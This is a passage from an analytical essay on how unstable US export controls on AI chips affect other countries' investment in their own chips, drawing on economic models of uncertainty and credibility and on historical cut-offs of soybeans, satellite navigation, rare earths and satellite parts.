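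Long construction times are another possible reason to start early. A firm that waits for prices to rise before it starts building will miss the first years of high prices. Bar-Ilan and Strange argued in 1996 that this could make even moderate uncertainty hasten investment. But Sødal (2001), in *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags*, found that they had confused the yearly volatility of the price with its spread over the whole construction period, an error that affected all of their numerical results.

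In Sødal's corrected example, a product costs 1 a year to make, and setting up production also costs 1. If the price never changes, a firm enters at a price of 1.025 or more. If the price has a yearly volatility of about 32% and construction is instant, the firm waits for a price of 1.59. If construction instead takes six years, it enters at 1.11. The lag removes most of the firm's reluctance, but the firm still requires a higher price than it would under certainty. At the moderate uncertainty that Bar-Ilan and Strange had in mind, uncertainty would lower the entry price only if construction took more than 12 years. With higher set-up costs, the required lag would be even longer.

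In other models, building early makes sense in more cases. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, finds that when the lag is long enough, investment first rises with uncertainty and then falls. Sarkar and Zhang (2013), in *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, find that uncertainty can stop deterring investment if the project's value is growing fast enough or the investor can recover enough of the money. Demand for AI compute is growing very fast, so the growth condition may hold for chips. Even so, construction time alone is a weak reason for a private company to build early.

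It is a better reason for a government worried about damage. If a factory takes four years to build and the cut-off comes after an early builder would have finished, a country that waited for the cut-off to start building goes without supply for four years, compared with one year in the example above.

### Supply that keeps opening and closing

US policy has gone back and forth since 2025, which the example with a permanent cut-off leaves out. Suppose instead that access opens and closes repeatedly, and ignore whether it is open today. Capacity again costs 100, so at 10% the money tied up in it costs 10 a year. The capacity saves the buyer 30 in a closed year and costs the buyer 5 in an open year, perhaps because somebody has to maintain an idle factory. If half of all years are closed, the capacity brings in an average of 12.5 a year, more than the 10 it costs. The buyer breaks even when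 supply is closed about 43% of the time.

A private chipmaker would receive only part of that saving. If it earns 15 in a closed year, when customers have nowhere else to go, and nothing in an open one, it needs supply to be closed 67% of the time to break even. If supply is closed between 43% and 67% of the time, the country would benefit from the capacity, but no private company will build it. The state can fix this by guaranteeing the chipmaker's sales, though not necessarily the full 15. If half of all years are closed, paying the chipmaker 5 in each open year is enough for it to break even.

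We can use the same numbers to separate the effect of instability from that of strictness. The two policies described earlier both deny half of a country's demand on average. One is a steady quota that supplies half every year, and the other is a coin toss each January for all or nothing. Under the quota, a factory of half the size costs 50 and is used every year, whereas under the coin toss a factory of any size is useless in half of all years.

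| | Steady quota | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer building for itself | Builds 50 of capacity and gains 10 a year | Builds 100 of capacity and gains 2.5 a year on average |
| Private chipmaker without a guarantee | Builds 50 of capacity and makes 2.5 a year | Builds nothing, because it would lose 2.5 a year on average |

At a given level of strictness, instability therefore stops the private chipmaker from building, while the buyer who builds for itself builds twice as much and benefits less from it. The overall effect on a country's chip industry depends on who pays for it. In the table, losing all supply is exactly twice as bad as losing half. It is probably more than twice as bad, because a country short of chips would give up the least important uses first. If so, the coin toss gives the buyer a stronger reason to build than the table shows.

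If a coin toss set US export policy every January, governments would have no reason to wait, because this year's result would reveal nothing about next year's. Bernanke points out that uncertainty has no effect on the decision to invest if investors don't expect it to shrink soon. A government that expects US policy to settle within a year or two should hold off, all else equal. If it has concluded that policy will never settle, it should plan for the average policy and, if that is bad enough, start building. The chip bills now before Congress could therefore delay investment even if they would make policy more stable once in force, because a chipmaker abroad might reasonably put off a factory until it knows whether they pass.

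Repeated opening and closing may also add capacity over time, because factories built in response to a closure are still there after reopening. In Sødal's example with 32% volatility and instant construction, the firm enters at a price of 1.59 but doesn't stop producing until the price falls to 0.68, well below its running cost of 1. It accepts losses because returning would mean paying the set-up cost again. Rodrik similarly argues that investment can remain after a reform fails if leaving costs more than staying. One closure that is long and convincing enough to get a factory built could therefore affect capacity for many years, an effect that a calculation based on the average share of closed years leaves out.

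### What happened when uncertainty changed

The most relevant evidence comes from tariffs. From 1980 the United States charged the same low tariffs on Chinese goods as on most other countries' goods, but only on a temporary basis. In the 1990s Congress voted every year on whether to revoke the low rates, and the House voted for revocation three times. In 2000 the average tariff was 4%, and revocation would have raised it to 31%. The low rates became permanent after China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. Tariffs barely changed, so economists could study the effect of removing the threat of higher ones.

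Handley and Limão (2017), in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, compared thousands of products, some of which had faced a much larger potential tariff than others. Chinese exports to the US grew faster where the threat had been greater, but only in industries where starting to export involved sunk costs. Option theory predicts this, since a firm with no sunk costs gains little by waiting. The result held after they allowed for trends in US imports from other countries and in Chinese exports elsewhere. They estimate that removing the threat explains about a third of the growth in Chinese exports to the US between 2000 and 2005, and that it was worth as much to American consumers as a permanent tariff cut of 13 percentage points.

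Removing the threat made tariffs more predictable and also lowered the average tariff exporters should expect. Handley and Limão attribute a large part of the effect to predictability alone. Their model separates the two by narrowing the range of possible tariffs without changing the average.

Other economists read the same episode differently. In *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty*, Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian (2024) find in monthly data that American importers stocked up before each year's decision and cut back after renewal. They infer that traders put the chance of losing the low tariffs at only about 3.2% a year. Since the tariff would have risen by 27 percentage points, the threat added less than one point to the expected tariff. In an earlier version, they conclude that the expected tariff mattered more than the uncertainty around it. In *Trade-Policy Dynamics*, Alessandria,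 Choi and Ruhl stress that trade takes years to adjust fully to lower barriers. Some of the export growth after 2001 may therefore have been a late response to the tariff cut of 1980.

These studies agree that the threat of a restriction changes behaviour before any restriction arrives. They disagree about whether instability has much effect of its own after controlling for how strict policy is expected to be, and this question matters more for forecasting the effects of chip policy.

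The stockpiling result applies more easily to chips. It was stronger for goods that are easy to store, and Alessandria and colleagues argue that the cost of holding stocks discourages new firms from entering an uncertain market. They add that trade may fall sharply after a tariff scare even if the tariff never comes, presumably because buyers are using up what they stored. AI chips are easy to store but lose value as better ones appear, so a stockpile is a quick hedge against unstable controls that lasts only a few years. It also lets a government postpone the decision about a factory.

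Broader studies of investment mostly find that uncertainty reduces it. In 2016, Baker, Bloom and Davis built an index of policy uncertainty from newspaper coverage, and Handley and Limão report that it helps predict falls in output and employment. This is weak evidence that uncertainty causes those falls, because a worsening economy also leads newspapers to write about uncertain policy. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (1996) found that, in a panel of US manufacturing firms, those facing more uncertainty invested less. It found no sign of the main mechanism by which, in theory, uncertainty could raise investment. Pindyck and Solimano compared countries in *Economic Instability and Aggregate Investment* and also found that uncertainty reduced investment. The effect was moderate, and largest in developing countries. If that pattern holds for AI, unstable controls would discourage private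 investment more in Indonesia or Brazil than in Japan.

Uncertainty can sometimes encourage investment. Brusco and Glass show that an unpredictable tax can do so if it tends to be light when capital is most productive. They find that US taxes follow this pattern, but the stimulus is equivalent to a subsidy of only around 1%. A domestic chipmaker would benefit from a much stronger version of this pattern if the US tended to cut off exports when demand for chips was highest, though nobody can count on that timing.

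Research spending may respond to uncertainty differently from factory building, because researchers can't know whether a line of work will succeed, and a rival may beat them if they pause. In *Racing with a rearview mirror*, Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026) model a race to innovate in which results arrive after a delay. The competitors gradually cut their spending, stop for a while and then start again. If results arrived immediately, they would spend steadily until they lost faith in the idea and then stop for good. The model covers uncertainty about the technology, not government policy, so it offers little evidence on whether export controls speed up research. Like Bernanke's cartel, though, it gives a reason to expect spending in bursts, so one year of low spending may not indicate a trend.

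### Security motives

Most of this evidence concerns private firms that wanted access to a foreign market. Chinese exporters in 2000 were investing to sell to Americans, and uncertainty about access made those investments riskier. A country building its own chips is investing in a replacement for US chips, so the threat of losing access to them could encourage that investment. In Handley and Limão's model, exporters hold back because they fear high tariffs, while domestic producers who compete with imports hold back because they fear low ones.

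A country also faces a different kind of loss than a firm does. A firm facing a 31% tariff can still sell at a worse price or sell elsewhere, but a country that Washington refuses to license may not be able to get enough frontier chips at any price. Much of the damage would fall on people other than the chipmaker, and a chipmaker that prevented it couldn't charge them for doing so. Studies of how firms invest therefore leave out most of what a government would be insuring against.

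Governments can also see value in waiting. The economy in Bernanke's cartel example is best thought of as run by a central planner, and the planner also pauses investment. *Trade Reforms, Credibility, and Development* models a government that has abolished tariffs, but whose public expects them to return. That government does best to tax private investment in goods that compete with imports and to subsidise investment in exports. A government that cared only about average prosperity might apply the same reasoning to chips, and discourage companies that fear a cut-off, which may never come, from building substitutes. Only a large security loss, or something similar, would justify encouraging them instead.

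Rivalry can also be a reason to build early. Pindyck notes that a firm may be unable to wait if a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one. Governments that see AI as a military contest may believe, rightly or wrongly, that they are in that position, and may therefore build when an ordinary investor would wait.

States can also influence the policy they are uncertain about. Most of the models above assume that the other side's policy changes regardless of what investors do. Rodrik's model is a partial exception, because in it the chance that a reform survives can depend on how much people invest. With chips, the feedback could work against private investors. As a country's own chips improve, Washington loses less by selling it American ones, and American companies have a stronger case for being allowed to sell them. If Washington then reopened sales, a private chipmaker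 in that country would suffer. Its government might be content, since it would have both the factory and the imports and could count the concession as part of the return on its money.

Only some governments can act on these motives, because most countries' disclosed spending on sovereign AI is far too small to pay for a chip industry. Most states that strongly feared being cut off would stockpile chips, use open-weight models and add suppliers, but they would remain about as dependent on foreign chipmaking as before.

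## Why is a promise of steady supply hard to believe?

Washington could remove much of this uncertainty by promising its customers a steady supply of chips and models, if they believed the promise. It is hard to believe because Washington gains from making it before a country depends on American compute, and may gain from breaking it afterwards. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem, now called time inconsistency, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences there. People build houses there anyway because they expect the government to protect the area once enough houses stand on it. Even if the government was sincere, its best policy changed once the houses were built.

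Suppose access to American compute is worth 100 a year to some country. A domestic substitute would give it 60 a year after costs if it keeps investing in the substitute, but only 30 if it relies on imports and stops investing. Once it depends on imports, it will accept any terms that leave it at least 30, so Washington can extract up to 70 a year in money or political concessions. A country that foresees this will keep investing in its own substitute, which gives it 60 and the United States nothing. If Washington could bind itself never to take more than 25, the country would import and keep 75, and both would be better off. But unless something enforces that limit, Washington could gain another 45 a year by breaking its promise once the country depended on imports.

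A supplier that cares about its reputation might keep the promise anyway. In this example, that depends on how long the customer would need to replace it. Suppose that a cheated customer rebuilds its substitute and never comes back, and that Washington discounts the future at 10% a year. If rebuilding takes four years, Washington gains 157 in today's money by breaking the promise and loses 188, so it keeps the promise. If rebuilding takes five years, it gains 188 and loses 171, so it breaks the promise. An administration that ignored everything beyond the next four years would break it even if the customer needed only two. Reputation therefore protects countries that could replace American chips quickly, and hardly any can. Other customers would notice the breach too, but that would add to Washington's losses only to the extent that they could buy elsewhere.

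### Dependence as a source of power

Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that a country gains power over a trading partner from its ability to stop the trade. This power is greater when the partner gains more from the trade and would find it harder to trade with anybody else. Generous terms can therefore make a partner dependent. Hirschman's main case was Germany in the 1930s, which offered attractive prices to its smaller neighbours to the south-east and became a customer they could not easily replace.

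Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended the idea to networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Most international payments and internet traffic pass through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it to collect information, or can cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). American cloud companies are such hubs, and European governments worry about both uses. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology sovereignty, who wants to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. The "long arm" is Washington's ability to reach other countries' data.

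Daniel Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) argues that a target resists harder if it expects more conflicts with the same opponent, because a concession now weakens its position in the next dispute. Governments are therefore keenest to use sanctions against adversaries, who concede least, and seldom threaten allies, who would concede more. On this theory, China would resist American pressure over chips even if doing so hurt it badly, while Japan would usually go along with it. But allies may come to expect more conflict with the United States. According to CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026), many countries are hedging against the possibility that Washington will change the rules or use their dependence as leverage, and tariff disputes have made them warier of American offers.

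Washington also wants things from its customers, such as help in stopping chips from reaching China. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat works only if the target is assured that it will be spared if it complies, because otherwise it has nothing to gain by complying. Suppose that each year access is worth 40 to a country and complying costs it 10. Complying is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of keeping access by more than 25 percentage points. If countries that comply keep access 70% of the time and countries that don't keep it 50% of the time, a sensible government refuses, because complying raises the chance by only 20 points.

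A country's odds of losing supply should be much lower if it cooperates with Washington than if it refuses. That difference matters more than how harsh the threat is, and unstable policy narrows it. The Diffusion Rule offered to double governments' quotas in return for a security agreement, but Commerce abandoned the rule four months after publishing it. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that in June 2026, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's models without warning or contractual remedy. Years of cooperation with Washington had not protected them.

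### A model of coercion and fragmentation

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, formally model what happens when everyone anticipates this. In their basic model, one dominant country, the hegemon, supplies a service that firms everywhere can use. Each of the many smaller countries has a home alternative that only its own firms can use. The hegemon's service and the home alternatives all become more productive as more firms adopt them, but only the hegemon's service can benefit from adoption worldwide. They have payment systems in mind, though they say the logic applies to any industry with economies of scale.

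First, every government sets taxes and subsidies on its own firms' use of the two services and can't change them later. The hegemon then makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it demand for payments and for changes in which service it uses. A firm that refuses loses access to the hegemon's service. Finally, the firms produce.

In the model, a firm will accept any demand from the hegemon that leaves it no worse off than losing access, so the hegemon takes the entire difference between the firm's profits with and without access. The hegemon widens this difference by encouraging firms everywhere to use its service, which makes the service more valuable. A planner who cared about the whole world would do this too. But the hegemon also discourages firms from using their home alternatives, because losing access hurts more when the alternative is weak. As a result, the world relies on the hegemon's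 service more than is efficient.

Each government knows that its firms will end up with only what they could have earned without the hegemon. Using the hegemon's service therefore brings the country no benefit, and it makes the home alternative worse by drawing firms away. Each government's best policy is to ban the hegemon's service and subsidise the home one. Every country does this, so the hegemon loses all its power and the world loses the gains from a shared system. Everyone would have been better off if the hegemon had been unable to coerce anybody.

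Countries also insure more than is good for them collectively. When one country leaves a shared service, the service becomes less useful to those that remain, which gives them a reason to leave too. The first country had no reason to consider the harm to the others. Clayton and his co-authors call the result a "fragmentation doom loop".

The hegemon can escape the loop by committing to take only a small fixed fraction of what firms earn with access. Other governments still tax its service a little as a defence, but the hegemon's demands cancel out the tax, and firms use the service as much as they would if nobody could coerce them. The hegemon then collects something instead of nothing. In the example with a substitute worth 60, any share below 40% would leave the customer better off importing. Clayton and colleagues conclude that a dominant country can benefit from international rules even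 if they constrain nobody else. They suggest that a weaker commitment to such rules in Washington and Beijing is one reason governments are now spending so much on economic security.

The model partly fits AI compute. Chips do have economies of scale, since designers spread huge fixed costs over all their customers and programmers write software for the most common chips. But the total ban comes from the simplest version of the model, and the authors treat it as an extreme case. It also depends on each country having a home alternative worth protecting. A country gives up little by importing American chips if its own would be nearly useless either way. In the model, China therefore has a much stronger reason to separate than Chile does.

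The model also fits Washington's aims towards China less well. The hegemon in the model threatens to withhold its service to get something in return, whereas the controls on the best chips are meant to keep them out of China. A promise to demand less would not help China, because Washington doesn't want to supply it with those chips. The model is a better guide to countries in between, from which Washington wants money, loyalty or help with enforcement.

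For those countries, its most useful result may be that the hegemon's power grows disproportionately as it approaches complete control of an input, so a little diversification can remove a lot of leverage. In a standard cost formula with an elasticity of substitution of 3, which means that buyers switch between suppliers fairly readily, losing a supplier that accounts for 95% of spending multiplies the cost of the input by about 4.5. If the supplier's share is 85%, the cost rises 2.6-fold, and at 75% it doubles.

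This calculation depends on the alternative supplier being able to sell more when customers turn to it. Huawei can't easily do so, because it is short of manufacturing capacity and memory. Dallas (2024) notes that American policymakers tend to identify chokepoints by market share, but a supplier's power also depends on how quickly its rivals can expand, so a modest share can give more power than a high one.

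Washington can also pressure foreign companies without going through their governments. In a June 2026 sequel, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger explain that this appeals to a hegemon because a company weighs only its own costs when it decides whether to comply, and these may be much smaller than the hegemon's benefit. A data-centre operator in Malaysia might therefore accept terms that its government would reject.

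### A believable ban also creates a market

The lack of credibility that worries America's customers may also discourage its competitors. A private chipmaker that would build a factory if a US export ban were permanent may not build one if it expects Washington to reopen sales half the time, as in the coin-toss example. A US government that wanted to hold back foreign chipmaking might therefore prefer not to make its bans too believable.

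There is plenty of evidence that denying access to technology encourages substitution. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes a surge in Chinese investment in substitutes partly to the loss of American technology. Columbia Business School's *Which Chokepoint Wins in a Game of Geoeconomic Top Trumps?* (2026) reports that Schreger told the *Financial Times* that Chinese firms become significantly more likely to shift suppliers and invest in domestic alternatives after restrictions. Neither finding separates the effects of a ban that firms expect to last from those of one they expect to end.

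*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises a game-theoretic model of export controls by Jiho Yoon and colleagues. In the model, controls that are too strict can lead the rival country to speed up its own innovation, while buyers can keep getting round controls that are too lenient. The most effective controls combine carefully targeted enforcement with compliance costs that the regulated firms can bear. This result is about how strict the controls are. Doubt about how long they will last should weaken the rival's push to innovate if private investors are paying for it, but may not if the state is.

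US export policy has tended to be less predictable for Washington's friends than for its rivals, although Washington could in principle do the reverse. The most stable part of the policy since 2022 has been the refusal to sell China the very best chips, which assures Chinese chipmakers of customers at the top of the market. Buyers in India or Brazil have faced a quota that never applied and a draft global rule that the Commerce Department withdrew before publication.

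### What could bind Washington?

Congress could guarantee supply by law, which would be harder to undo than a regulation. But such a law would almost certainly contain a national security exception, and Congress could repeal it. The chip bills attached to this year's defence bill would do little to constrain a president who wanted to tighten the controls.

Treaties have a similar weakness. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a member take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in wartime or another international emergency. An American government that cut off chips would probably invoke that kind of clause. Presidents have also withdrawn the United States from treaties without a vote in Congress, though approving a treaty takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

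A long licence gives a buyer something more concrete than a promise. Export licences normally last four years, which is enough time to build a large data centre and fill it with chips, but BIS can revise, suspend or revoke them without notice. The buyer's main protection is early delivery, because the US government can stop a shipment much more easily than it can take back delivered chips.

New hardware could remove even that protection. Ansari reviews proposals for chips that their maker or a government could disable remotely, and expects importing countries to resist such chips because they would leave a few chip-producing states in control. The same technology could, in theory, make a promise of steady supply more credible. One proposal would require a majority of a defined group of governments to approve certain training runs, so that no government could decide alone. Ansari considers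 cryptographic control by several parties the most speculative of the 20 mechanisms reviewed.

Agreements between governments are quicker to reach. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports that the State Department launched a programme in August 2026 to speed up AI-related trade with allies, and the chip agreements with Gulf states are also of this kind. Such agreements usually bind a government only politically, and the next president may not feel bound at all.

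Even within one administration, it can be unclear who is able to promise a steady supply. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, an essay from June 2026, contrasts three official positions. The American AI Exports Program is meant to let customers own technology that American companies build. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, calls digital sovereignty a trap and wants countries to innovate inside trusted coalitions instead. The Commerce Department, which runs the export programme, also ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access. A foreign minister with an assurance from one of these officials would have good reason to ask whether the others agreed.

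The American AI Exports Program is Washington's main attempt to win over such customers. American companies form consortia that compete for federal support to sell bundles of chips, cloud services and models abroad (CNAS, *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution*, 2026). The Commerce Department has since renamed the program SI (for "super intelligence") Exports, and in November it chose 33 consortia. Those consortia will get priority export reviews, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026).

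An exporter given priority review gets a faster decision but can still be refused. A federal notice makes any help under the programme conditional, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen AI* (2026). News of the 33 winners came on 19 November, the same day that the new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil took effect. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, worry that the programme will approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If so, it adds little to what foreign customers already had.

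CNAS recommends technical measures because it doubts that spoken assurances will be enough. One is confidential computing, which lets a government run AI on sensitive data without the cloud company seeing it. This protects against spying, but the company can still switch off the service. Another is to offer open-weight American models, which Washington could not switch off later, though the customer would still need chips to run them. The United States would also lose the ability to stop misuse, so CNAS would promote only models that had passed rigorous safety evaluations.

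Customers can make Washington's promise more believable if they have something it needs. *Export Controls Game* (Yea, 2024) models a contest in which China answers American chip controls by restricting exports of essential raw materials. Mutual threats can sustain a bargain even without trust, as in the truce that led Washington to suspend the Affiliates Rule. The Netherlands and South Korea also have leverage, through chipmaking machines and memory. Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the controls depend on how supply is spread across countries, so Washington needs to avoid alienating key suppliers. Most countries that want American chips have no comparable leverage.

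### The case for keeping a free hand

American officials have a serious objection, that AI changes too fast for long-term promises. If the government had committed to steady supply before Anthropic built models that could find critical flaws in every major operating system and browser, it might have been unable to limit who could use those models. Officials also have to respond when chip designers work around export limits. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts that after Nvidia designed around the 2022 limits, then Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if it happened again, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

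Fixed numbers also go out of date. Ansari makes this point about the European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that does not change as frontier training compute grows. The same would happen to a guaranteed quota. If the frontier continues to grow fivefold a year, a promise of enough computing power for one frontier training run today would cover less than 1% of a frontier run three years from now, so the customer would fall behind even if the promise were kept in full.

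These are good arguments against fixed promises, but they don't justify complete discretion. Washington could tie a quota to the size of the frontier, for example. Officials may also act slowly even when they are free to act quickly. Despite Raimondo's warning, Nvidia sold its next workaround, the H20, for about a year before the government intervened.

Chavez argues that Washington can't credibly promise never to cut off its allies, but that it can set clear rules for when it would do so and eventually put them into law. Such rules might name the grounds for a cut-off and require both the agreement of more than one agency and notice to customers. They would have made a difference in June 2026, when Commerce acted by a letter that no other agency had reviewed.

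Washington would give up little by promising notice before it cuts off chip exports. Buyers would stockpile during the notice period, but they would need months to install a cluster and many more to train anything important. By contrast, somebody could misuse a dangerous model within hours, so a government that feared this would want to act at once. But losing a model they already use hurts customers sooner than losing new chips. Washington can therefore make this promise most easily for chips, while customers need it most for models, at least in the short run.

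## What happened when other technologies were cut off?

Governments have cut off, or had the power to cut off, foreign buyers' access to satellites, computers, minerals and soybeans. The buyers often tried to build a substitute. Some succeeded, but it usually took ten years or more, and several "independent" substitutes still contained foreign parts. Most of these episodes don't show whether buyers were reacting to how strict the policy was or how unpredictable it was. The clearest exception is an American embargo that lasted about three months.

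### Soybeans in 1973

In the winter of 1972–73, the anchovy catch off Peru failed. Anchovies were an important protein in animal feed, so feed makers rushed to buy soybeans instead, and soybean prices jumped. President Nixon, who was trying to control inflation, banned soybean exports in June 1973. The harvest was larger than expected, and the ban was over by 1 October.

The US soybean embargo shocked Japan, which imported 97% of its soybeans and got about 90% from American farmers. The US had cancelled contracts without consulting Japan (Colussi, Coppess and colleagues, 2025, *Trade Conflicts and Long-Term Consequences*). Japan responded by helping to pay for the development of soybean farming in the Cerrado, a Brazilian savannah with poor soil. The Japanese and Brazilian governments shared the cost, which JICA's *Transformed Brazil as a Large Agricultural Country* puts at 68.4 billion yen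 over about 20 years.

The programme had little effect on production in the 1970s. But Brazil's soybean area has grown from 19 million acres in 1977 to 117 million, while the American area has grown from 58 million to 86 million. In 2013, forty years after the embargo, Brazil overtook the United States in soybean exports.

The embargo was only one cause of Brazil's rise as a soybean producer. *Japan's 21-year aid program helped put Brazil on the soybean map* lists it fifth among the causes, after the work of Embrapa, the Brazilian research agency that bred soybeans for tropical day lengths. Brazil founded Embrapa in April 1973, two months before the embargo. Much of the later growth came from Chinese demand, and China bought 73% of Brazil's soybean exports in 2024.

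The embargo lasted three months, little more than 1% of the 20 years, so it barely changed how many soybeans Japan could buy over the period. Japan was paying to depend less on a seller that had cut it off without warning, which is good evidence that instability alone can lead a country to hedge. However, Japan hedged by finding a second foreign supplier and went on importing nearly all its soybeans.

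### GPS, Galileo and BeiDou

The US Air Force built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for the military and lets civilians use it for free. Until 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less precise. Europe began work on its own system, Galileo, in the mid-1990s, and its supporters argued that Europe should not rely on a foreign military that could shut the service off at will. Lewis (2004) argues in *Galileo and GPS* that there was no chance of that happening to Europe and concludes that the main motive was political. French President Jacques Chirac had warned that Europe would become an "American vassal" without Galileo.

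The United States tried to give Europe less reason to build Galileo. In 1996 President Clinton promised to stop degrading the civilian GPS signal within ten years. He stopped it in May 2000, which Lewis attributes largely to fear that degradation was encouraging other countries to build rival systems. European governments still released the main development money for Galileo in 2002. By 2003 American officials had accepted that they couldn't stop the project, and in 2004 the two sides agreed to make the systems compatible.

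US policy on civilian GPS was steady and becoming more generous, so instability can't explain why Europe built Galileo. Many European leaders objected to depending on an American decision at all. SpaceNews reports that the European Commission kept citing the threat of a shut-off even though US officials called it inconceivable. If governments feel the same way about AI chips, a more predictable export policy may do little to dissuade them from pursuing independent frontier AI.

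Free GPS did drive away private investors, who were supposed to pay for most of Galileo and recover the money by charging users. That plan collapsed in 2007, according to Air & Space's *The Galileo Project*, when it became clear that the Pentagon was happy to let the rest of the world use GPS for free. The European Union then paid for Galileo from its own budget. The outcome resembles the earlier coin-toss example, in which a private chipmaker builds nothing but a buyer still builds for itself.

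Building an independent satellite navigation system took Europe longer and cost more than planned. The European Court of Auditors judged the management of the project, Galileo, inadequate in *The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (2009). By then Galileo was five years late and €2.25 billion over its projected cost of €3.33 billion, according to Inside GNSS's *European Court of Auditors Lambastes Galileo Satellite Navigation Program*. French auditors later put the cost at $14.2 billion, against an original budget of $5 billion, according to GPS Daily's *European Satellite Project Over Budget 13 Years Late*. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, eight years after it was due to be in operation.

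China had a better reason to worry, because the United States would be very unlikely to let Chinese missiles use GPS during a war over Taiwan. No American promise about peacetime access would have addressed that concern. The main purpose of China's system, BeiDou, was to end its armed forces' reliance on GPS, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Alternative to GPS and its Implications for the United States*. China started the project in 1994 and completed global coverage in 2020, at a reported cost of about $10 billion.

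### Rare earths after 2010

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use, often in tiny amounts, in magnets, catalysts and electronics. China mined about 98% of the world's supply in 2009. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the rest of the year by 72%. In September, after a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard vessels, China stopped shipments to Japan for two months without announcing an embargo. It added export taxes and further quotas in 2011. It lost a case at the World Trade Organization in 2014 and dropped the quotas in 2015. Prices rose by a factor of 10 to 45, depending on the metal.

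Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, measured how industries that use rare earths responded. They scored each industry by how much it needed these metals and how hard the metals were to replace, then compared industries before and after 2010. Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average produced 7.4% more patents on using rare earths efficiently or doing without them, and its exports grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster. They found no clear effect on patents or exports inside China, where the metals stayed plentiful.

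A model of world trade offers an explanation. When an input is hard to replace, a higher price makes it more profitable to invent ways of using less of it. In the model, China's restrictions seriously harm other countries if technology stays fixed, but nearly all of that harm disappears if companies can innovate.

New supply came much more slowly than new patents. Molycorp reopened the Mountain Pass rare-earth mine in California and soon went bankrupt. Lynas, an Australian company, faced protests and lawsuits over radioactive waste at its refinery in Malaysia. But it had $250 million in loans and equity from the Japanese trading company Sojitz and Jogmec, a Japanese government body, according to *How Japan built a rare-earth supply chain without China* (Davis 2025), and it survived the fall in prices. Two companies are too few to prove much, but theory also suggests that a new supplier needs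 state backing when the dominant one may return to the market.

The study does not separate the effects of instability from those of strictness, because China's policy became harsher and less predictable at the same time. Alfaro and colleagues argue that companies innovated so much because they expected the restrictions to last or come back. But the surge in new patents faded after 2015, when China lifted its quotas, which suggests that companies were responding more to high prices than to lasting distrust. Japan's government, by contrast, was still investing in foreign rare-earth projects in 2020, 2022 and 2023, so a cut-off may influence governments for longer than companies.

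Even so, Japan remains dependent on China for rare earths. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from 85% in 2009 to 58% in 2020 (Solís and Tagami, *What lessons can be learned from Japan's critical minerals strategy*), but was about 76% in January 2026 (Sanderson 2026, *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains*). The latter figure covers only one month, and the volumes fluctuate a lot (Maekawa and Inajima 2026, *Japan leans more on China for rare earths despite lower imports*). But Japan still relies on China for refined dysprosium and terbium, which magnets need to work at high temperatures. In January 2026, China also banned exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses if they could strengthen Japan's armed forces.

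Sanderson nevertheless calls Japan the most successful country outside China at diversifying. The United States, which was not the main target of the 2010 scare, did much less in response. Sanderson reports that it had no capacity to make the main type of rare-earth magnet before 2025, when China imposed new controls. The US government has since committed almost $3 billion to rare-earth companies.

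### Satellites without American parts

The United States began regulating commercial satellites as weapons in 1976, under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). In 1996 it moved them to the Commerce Department's looser rules. Congress sent them back to the State Department in 1999, after American companies allegedly helped China find out why its rockets had failed. They returned to Commerce in 2014.

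In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space adopted a policy of building "ITAR-free" satellites, with no parts that would need a State Department licence. *The First Barrier*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, reports that other European companies developed replacements for American components, including a satellite motor. Alcatel's market share rose from around 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004, according to an article in The Space Review. Meanwhile the American share of satellite manufacturing fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. US officials and industry leaders often cited these events as proof that export controls had created a foreign competitor.

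*The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) makes a strong case against this account. The American share was back near its old level by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, while ITAR still applied. The industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, and the first ITAR-free satellite launched in April 2005, too late to explain most of the decline. The dot-com crash is a more likely cause. By 2013 the manufacturer had dropped its ITAR-free line, whose best-selling model turned out to have contained American parts all along, because US suppliers had neglected to get licences.

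Hoffner's figures cover complete satellites, so they could miss business lost by American parts makers. In a 2014 government survey, 257 respondents said that US rules had encouraged foreign organisations to design without American products or avoid buying them. This effect seems more plausible than the rise of a whole rival industry.

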